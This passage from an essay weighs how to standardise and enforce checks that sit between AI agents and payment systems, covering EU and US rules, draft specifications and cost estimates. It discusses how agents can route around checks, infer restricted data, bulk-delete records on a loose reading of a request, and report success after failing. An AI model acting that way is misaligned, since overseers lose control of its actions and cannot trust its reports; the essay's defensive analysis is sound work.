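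CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies responsible, missed that date. Smith, who writes about AI standards, attributes the delay partly to the complexity of the subject, limited resources and the need for agreement in an unusually large and diverse committee. In October 2025, the two bodies decided to skip the final formal vote on delayed standards that had passed public consultation, and to leave comments from that consultation for the next version (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). They also set up a smaller group to finish the most delayed drafts. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus.

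In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties as well, to December 2027 for most listed high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay weakened an argument Resilient Cyber had made for AARM, that deadlines in August 2026 would push companies towards such controls.

EN 18286, the first harmonised standard under the Act, gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers how a provider manages quality. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* explains that a provider that follows the standard is presumed to conform to Article 17 of the Act, which covers the same subject.

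EN 18286 sets rules for the company that provides an agent, so it can apply even when the agent's behaviour varies between runs. An auditor can ask, for example, whether the provider has a procedure for testing a new model. But a provider whose procedures are in order can pass this audit even if its payment server accepts expired approvals, as long as nobody has tested that case.

Standards for accuracy and robustness would have to address the variation. They would need separate targets for the model and for the check at the boundary, because a 0.1% failure rate may be tolerable when the model summarizes invoices but not when the check has to refuse forged approvals.

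Even a complete set of standards might not cover the small firm. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes decisions about jobs and people's creditworthiness, but not the payment of suppliers' invoices. A vendor of an ordinary accounting agent could therefore lawfully ignore the high-risk standards unless its customers asked for them.

### State laws and the White House accord

American states have so far concentrated on much larger harms. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents, and disclose how they use outside assessors. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. Neither SB 53 nor New York's similar RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires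 a vendor to check Alice's account number.

A state could require an audit of payment checks, but companies would have little reason to comply unless the state actively enforced the law. Since 2023, New York City has required yearly bias audits of certain hiring software. When the city reviewed 32 companies, it identified one case of non-compliance. The state comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

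The federal government chose a voluntary approach. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. An auditor might discover a missing check, but the accord has no legal penalty for failing to add it. A company that publicly promises a control and doesn't provide it may still face a deception case under existing consumer law, but a vendor could avoid that risk by promising less.

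### The candidates compared

The table applies the three conditions to a vendor whose agent can pay an invoice without a valid approval.

| Candidate | Detection | Possible loss for the vendor | Motive to act | Binding effect at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that use MCP and A2A | Failed connections only | Lost connections | Strong for formats, weak for checks | Message formats |
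| Agentic AI Foundation | Possible through new tests | Loss of a mark, if it creates one | Weak, since members would pay for the check | No payment check |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Possible through certification | Loss of a designation | Some, as it promotes AARM | Depends on buyers |
| Microsoft and other platform owners | Possible for agents they host or sell | Exclusion from the platform | Some, if users blame the platform | Their own terms |
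| OWASP and authors of IETF drafts | None of their own | None | Strong | None until someone with power adopts the text |
| AIUC-1 and insurers | Tests and claims | Higher price or no cover | Strong for insured losses | Vendors that choose to take part |
| Card networks | Disputed purchases | Cost of disputes, or exclusion | Strong | Their terms for card payments |
| European banks | Good when the owner approves each payment | Refused payment | Strong, because of refunds | Exact amount and payee, with exceptions |
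| NIST | Possible through evaluations | None by itself | Some | None until a buyer or regulator requires its guidance |
| AI Act authorities | Audits and inspections | Fines or removal from the market | Strong for high-risk uses | High-risk duties start in December 2027 |
| State authorities | Company reports and some audits | Fines | Mostly for catastrophic harm | Disclosure by large developers |
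| White House accord | Outside auditors | No legal penalty | Mostly reputation | Voluntary promises |

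## The case for a standard, premise by premise

The case for turning a boundary specification into a standard rests on five premises:

1. Vendors replace their models every few months, but a proposed payment still has to pass one last point before money moves.
2. The most important rules at that point can be exact enough for two strangers to apply them identically.
3. An outsider can test whether a product follows them.
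4. Somebody has the power and the motive to make vendors lose by breaking them.
5. The rules prevent more harm than they cost.

If all five premises hold, a specification of those rules can become a working standard. An industry could also adopt a standard that isn't worth its cost, but a bank or a government would have little reason to enforce it.

### The boundary stays put

According to Errico, who wrote the AARM specification, the stable security boundary is the point where an agent's action reaches a tool, because agents will still act on outside systems however models and frameworks change. This fits what happened in July 2026, when MCP dropped its sessions. Developers had to change how their software handled messages, but banks still required a credential to move money.

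However, an agent is less tied to known routes than older software. Steinder and Franke (2026) point out in *Towards an Agent Operating System* that an agent can find and call new services while it works, so nobody can list at installation all the permissions it will need. A firm that starts with one route to its bank account may have three within days.

An agent that finds a new route to the bank still can't make a payment if the bank accepts orders only from the payment server. The same approach works for databases and anything else protected by a credential. It doesn't work for bad advice or a message sent through an open web form, because neither requires a credential that someone could withhold. The premise is therefore true of a useful but limited class of actions.

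### The rules can be exact

A critic could accept that some rules are exact but object that they miss the mistakes people care about. In an example from Steinder and Franke, a user asks an agent to clean up old records, and the agent takes this as permission to delete records in bulk. A rule that lets the agent use the deletion tool would allow the bulk deletion. Fatmi concedes the more general point that requests with quite different purposes can produce the same action, and that a check that receives only the action can't distinguish between them.

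Steinder and Franke's remedy is to classify actions as reversible, compensable (a later action can make up for the harm) or irreversible, and to require extra authorisation for irreversible ones. This rule is exact only if the specification assigns the classes. If vendors assign them, one may call a bank transfer compensable because the bank can ask for the money back, while another calls it irreversible because the recipient may refuse.

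They also expect engineers to manage identity and authorisation fairly soon by extending existing mechanisms. Rules about the meaning of ordinary language need new theory, because nobody yet has a formal language for writing them in a form that software can reliably apply. A standard limited to identity and authorisation would leave out AARM's check of the user's intent, but two vendors could implement that standard the same way.

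### Outsiders can test compliance

A laboratory can test a payment server with a script and a test bank, but the installed system needs a separate audit. The groups writing specifications also disagree about the right verdict, which is a less obvious problem.

*Introducing AARTS* (Křoustek, 2026) presents a draft standard from the security company Gen. Under AARTS, an agent platform requests a verdict from separate security software before the agent acts. If that software crashes or takes too long, the platform lets the action through and logs the failure. AARM's core requirements forbid letting the action through. Suppose a tester switches off the security software just before the agent pays Alice. No product could meet both standards, because AARTS requires the payment to go through and AARM forbids it.

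Křoustek's reason is that delays matter in tools for programmers, and he expects businesses to want a different setting. This is sensible because a programmer can usually undo a bad edit more easily than a firm can recover a payment. Both rules are easy to test, but a common standard would have to specify which actions go ahead when the check fails, instead of setting one rule for everything an agent does.

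### Someone can enforce the rules

This is the weakest premise in 2026. European banks and card networks have power over payments, but hardly anyone uses similar power over the checks inside agent vendors' products.

Errico describes a deadlock over agents that run on their vendors' own systems. The vendors have little reason to let customers add a check until customers demand it, and customers can't demand a particular kind of check without a standard to refer to. Publishing AARM gives customers something to put in their contracts, but it doesn't give them a reason to ask for a check if most of the harm from a missing one falls on other people.

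The history of encryption on the web is more encouraging. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) recount in *From TCP/IP to MCP* that the technology for HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, was ready by the late 1990s. For years, websites used it mainly for financial transactions, where the card industry required it. In 2017, half of the most popular websites still sent unencrypted pages by default. HTTPS became widespread after websites could get free certificates, browsers began to warn about unencrypted connections, and the US government required encryption on federal sites.

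A website owner who adds encryption mostly protects other people, as does a vendor that adds a payment check. Browser makers came to enforce encryption anyway, so enforcers can emerge even where those who pay for a measure get little of the benefit. But that took about two decades, and a bank would have a harder task with agents. A browser can tell at once whether a connection is encrypted, whereas a bank that receives a signed approval can't tell whether the vendor's software checked the payment against it.

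### The gain exceeds the cost

For a single payment, let *p* be the chance of an error that the check would stop, *L* the loss from that error, *f* the chance that the check refuses a good payment, *c* the cost of sorting out the refusal, and *k* the cost of running the check. The check is worth having if

*pL* > *fc* + *k*.

Suppose a wrong payment loses 400 euros. The check refuses one good payment in 1,000, each refusal costs 5 euros of staff time, and each check costs a tenth of a cent to run. The right-hand side is then 0.6 cents, so the check pays for itself if it stops at least one wrong payment for about every 67,000 payments checked.

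The computing time hardly matters. In Fatmi's test on a single machine, half of all decisions took no more than 2.24 milliseconds, and 95 percent no more than 9.61. The owner's time is much more expensive. If the owner spends 30 seconds approving each payment, at 30 euros an hour, that adds 25 cents per payment, and the check has to stop one wrong payment in about every 1,600 payments to cover its cost. The required rate also depends on the value of the action. Where an error would lose only one euro, even the automatic check has to stop one error in every 167 actions.

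These costs are invented, and neither Errico nor Fatmi reports *p* from real firms. Still, the calculation suggests that a standard should start with actions that can cause large losses, and should let an owner approve many payments with one precise permission instead of clicking each time.

### An operating system for agents

Backers of agent standards often compare them with the protections inside ordinary computers. Larsson (2026), in *Agent Identity, Trust and Lifecycle Protocol (AITLP)*, calls his Internet-Draft an operating-system layer for agents. He likens its limits on an agent to an operating system's memory protection and calls the analogy "architecturally precise". No IETF working group had adopted the draft, and this version was due to expire on 5 October 2026.

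Part of the comparison is sound. In Larsson's example, an agent that handles invoices has a list of three tools, which let it read an invoice, check the tax and flag a problem. The system has to reject a call to any tool not on the list, much as a processor rejects an address that isn't in the program's page table.

Other rules in the draft have no such counterpart. An agent must reason only about concepts in its own domain, but no check at the boundary can show what a model is reasoning about. The system must also suspend an agent whose behaviour drifts from its mandate, and one sign of drift is a gradual increase in the average scope of its requests. Two vendors could easily disagree about when that has happened.

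The comparison gets weaker still when it comes to adoption:

| | Memory protection | Type systems | Agent boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the check examine? | Each memory access, against a table | A program, before it runs | Each proposed action, against a permission and the record of its use |
| Who controls the platform? | Makers of chips and operating systems | Makers of compilers and browsers | Agent vendors, the firms that install agents, and services such as banks |
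| Can anyone avoid the check? | Ordinary programs can't | Programmers can often choose another language, but a website can't switch off a browser's check | An agent can if it has another credential or route |
| Who pays? | Platform makers, and developers who have to adapt old programs | Programmers who have to satisfy the check | Vendors, and customers who wait for approvals |
| Who benefits? | The computer's owner, almost at once | Programmers who find their own bugs, and users | Customers, and outsiders such as banks and payees |

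A company can run an agent without AITLP, so the draft would need a platform owner to require it. Larsson writes that no agent operates without an AITLP identity, just as no application runs without an operating system's basic services. But programs depend on the operating system because it controls the memory they need, and AITLP has no such control over agents.

The analogy works best when the bank is the platform. The bank controls the account as an operating system controls memory, so it can refuse an order whatever the agent does. If the vendor runs the only check, and the agent's credential works without that check, the arrangement is more like relying on a program to protect its own memory.

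### A virtual machine for AI models

Seven researchers, most of them from Microsoft, proposed a different analogy on the blog of SIGPLAN, a professional group for programming-language specialists (SIGPLAN, August 2025). They want a standard virtual machine around AI models, inspired by Java's. If a user asked to book a flight, the model would request the booking tool, and the virtual machine would call it only if it was on a list of allowed tools.

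The researchers hope that a specification would let a company replace one model with another while keeping the same tools and security controls. This is harder than moving a Java program between computers, because Java's specification fixes what each instruction does, whereas a model's behaviour comes from its training. The researchers acknowledge that developers would have to include the specification in the training data. Even then, a new model might choose a different tool or enter a different amount. The permission check would still work, because it doesn't depend on which model made the request.

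They also admit that a model might work out information it isn't allowed to read. Suppose an agent can't open Bob's salary file but can read the monthly payroll totals. If the total rises from 41,000 to 44,500 euros when Bob joins and nothing else changes, the agent can infer that he earns 3,500 euros a month, even though every file access obeyed the rules. This supports using the virtual machine for actions such as payments, but it is a reason to expect less from it for keeping secrets.

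The SIGPLAN post is a proposal for discussion, not a finished specification. Steinder and Franke have tested the broader operating-system analogy in more detail. They took 13 services that computers already provide and asked what would have to change for agents. Several of these services depend on programs reporting their own status accurately. An operating system can generally rely on a program's report that it has finished, but an agent may report success after failing, which is another reason to rely on the bank's records.

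### Should the standard come before the market settles?

Errico wants requirements in place before proprietary products divide the market, and Křoustek's experience shows why. His company built security software for several agent platforms and found that they reported different information. When an agent installed a package, one platform reported the package's name, its source and whether the user had asked for it. Another reported only the text of the command, and a third reported nothing. As a result, the company could detect and block some actions on one platform that it couldn't detect on another.

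AARTS tries to solve this with 19 points at which a platform must consult the security software, although the most basic level of conformance requires only two. But publishing early doesn't determine which specification the market adopts if several groups do it at once, and AARTS adds to the fragmentation because it conflicts with AARM on what to do when the check fails.

Fatmi is more cautious and expressly does not claim that the industry should standardise his boundary. He argues that pressure for a shared interface arises when one organisation has to verify another's decisions. If a single firm approves and makes its own payments, it can record them however it likes. But if vendor A approves Alice's payment and vendor B makes it, B needs to know exactly which action A approved, under which version of the policy, on what facts and who gave the approval. An auditor investigating the payment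 a year later needs the same information.

That is a good guide to what vendors will need to share, but a weaker one to whether they will make good decisions, since two companies could exchange readable records of careless approvals. Fatmi cites OAuth as a precedent, but OAuth's standard tokens spread long before companies agreed on what the permissions inside them meant.

Others think working practice should come before a standard, and their favourite example is the defeat of Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). ISO and an international telephone body developed OSI in the 1980s as a complete set of network standards, and the European Community and large vendors such as IBM and DEC supported it. But its committees spent years reconciling national and commercial interests before anyone had built the whole system, and the result was so complex that companies struggled to make compatible products.

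OSI's rival, TCP/IP, was already running. ARPANET, the American research network from which the internet grew, had switched to it entirely on 1 January 1983. The engineers who developed TCP/IP tested working software and revised the specifications as they went. Bucknall and colleagues write that by the early 1990s many OSI committees were coordinating their work by email sent over TCP/IP. The growth of the web then made TCP/IP practically impossible to displace.

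*AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective* (2025) concludes that rigid standards may stifle innovation. Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Agent Protocols Tech Tree* (2026) similarly places agent protocols in the internet's tradition of "rough consensus and running code", in which builders agree on what works without an authority imposing it.

But TCP/IP is a format, and its success is weak evidence of how a safety rule spreads. A payment check has no network effect, and the main alternative to adopting one is to do nothing. TCP/IP had no way to verify the stated sender of a message, and the security measures that engineers later added to the internet are better precedents. They spread slowly. DNSSEC, which protects the directory of internet addresses from forgery, dates from 2005, and adoption is still below 10 percent, according to Bucknall and colleagues. A measure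 against false claims about where internet traffic should go only recently reached half of its potential coverage.

Bucknall and colleagues see the same problem beginning to appear in MCP. One study they cite tested MCP servers that used authorisation and found a flaw in the way 96.6 percent of them registered new clients. The November 2025 specification moved to another method but kept the old one as a fallback so that existing software would still work. MCP had more than 70,000 potential servers about 15 months after its launch, while the internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of computers. Agent developers may therefore have much less time before changes become hard to make, though Bucknall and colleagues don't claim to have shown that MCP already has a lasting security deficit.

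*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) praises the fast, open process behind TCP/IP, but warns that nobody can add certification once fragmented practices are entrenched. That warning is too strong, since HTTPS did eventually spread. QUIC, a newer way of carrying internet traffic, suggests a compromise. According to *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (2026), Google had already made QUIC highly successful, but it needed years of standardisation and significant redesign before it became a basic part of the internet.

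For agents, it makes sense to standardise a few exact rules early and leave the rest to experiment. The rule "one approval for one action" is short, and two teams could build and test it in months. That is very different from specifying a complete network before anyone has used it. Rules for checking the user's intent should wait, because vendors are still trying different methods and an early rule could lock in a bad one. If independent teams tried the exact rules and had to rewrite most of them, that would be a good reason to delay them too.

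### Would certification favour large vendors?

Suppose certification costs 60,000 euros a year. A vendor with 60,000 customers pays one euro per customer, while a start-up with 200 customers pays 300. If every new version needs another test, the start-up may also have to release improvements less often.

Web encryption provides some evidence for this worry. Certificates used to cost money and were difficult to install, and Bucknall and colleagues report that the burden was prohibitive for many smaller websites. Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority, removed much of that burden by issuing certificates automatically and for free. The parallel isn't exact, because a website's certificate doesn't certify that its software is safe. There is also not much direct evidence from agents yet.

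A standard's backers could follow the same approach with a free, automatic test suite. A vendor would then have to retest the payment server only when that server changed, not when the model changed. A start-up could also buy a certified payment server instead of building one. That would lower the cost but could make small companies dependent on a few suppliers, which might also be their competitors.

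Large companies may also write the rules. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP and A2A, allows at most eight top-tier members. Each of them has a seat on the foundation's governing board, while the next tier shares one seat and the lower tiers have none. For the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the charter. Bucknall and colleagues contrast the foundation with the IETF, where a committee of ten randomly selected contributors appoints much of the leadership, though large companies have a lot of influence there too. They don't accuse anyone of abusing their powers at the foundation.

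The objection is a good reason to keep certification cheap and to give small vendors a say in the tests, but a weaker reason to have no standard. Without one, a cautious customer may buy from a famous company, and a start-up whose payment check is better has no accepted way to prove that.

### Would a management standard work better?

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies to the organisation that develops or uses AI and doesn't prescribe what an agent must refuse. The organisation has to set a policy, assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibilities, monitor results, audit itself and correct problems. An outside auditor can certify that it does so.

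A management standard has an advantage when systems keep changing. If a vendor replaces its model, a list of expected answers may be out of date the next day, but the duty to assess the new model still applies. The standard can also address things that no payment server controls, such as misleading advice, poor staff training or a forgotten bank login. It is probably the better choice for an agent that only gives tax advice.

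However, each organisation chooses its controls based on its own risk assessment. Two certified vendors may therefore treat expired approvals differently, and both may have documented their reasons properly. As with the EU's standard for quality management, an auditor may never test the server itself.

The argument from change is also weaker when applied to the limits of an agent's authority. A new model may write better invoices or make different mistakes, but permission to pay Alice still doesn't cover a payment to Bob. A company can use both kinds of standard by making the exact tests one of the controls in its management system. The auditor would then ask for the latest test results, and a server that accepted an expired approval would count against the company's certificate.
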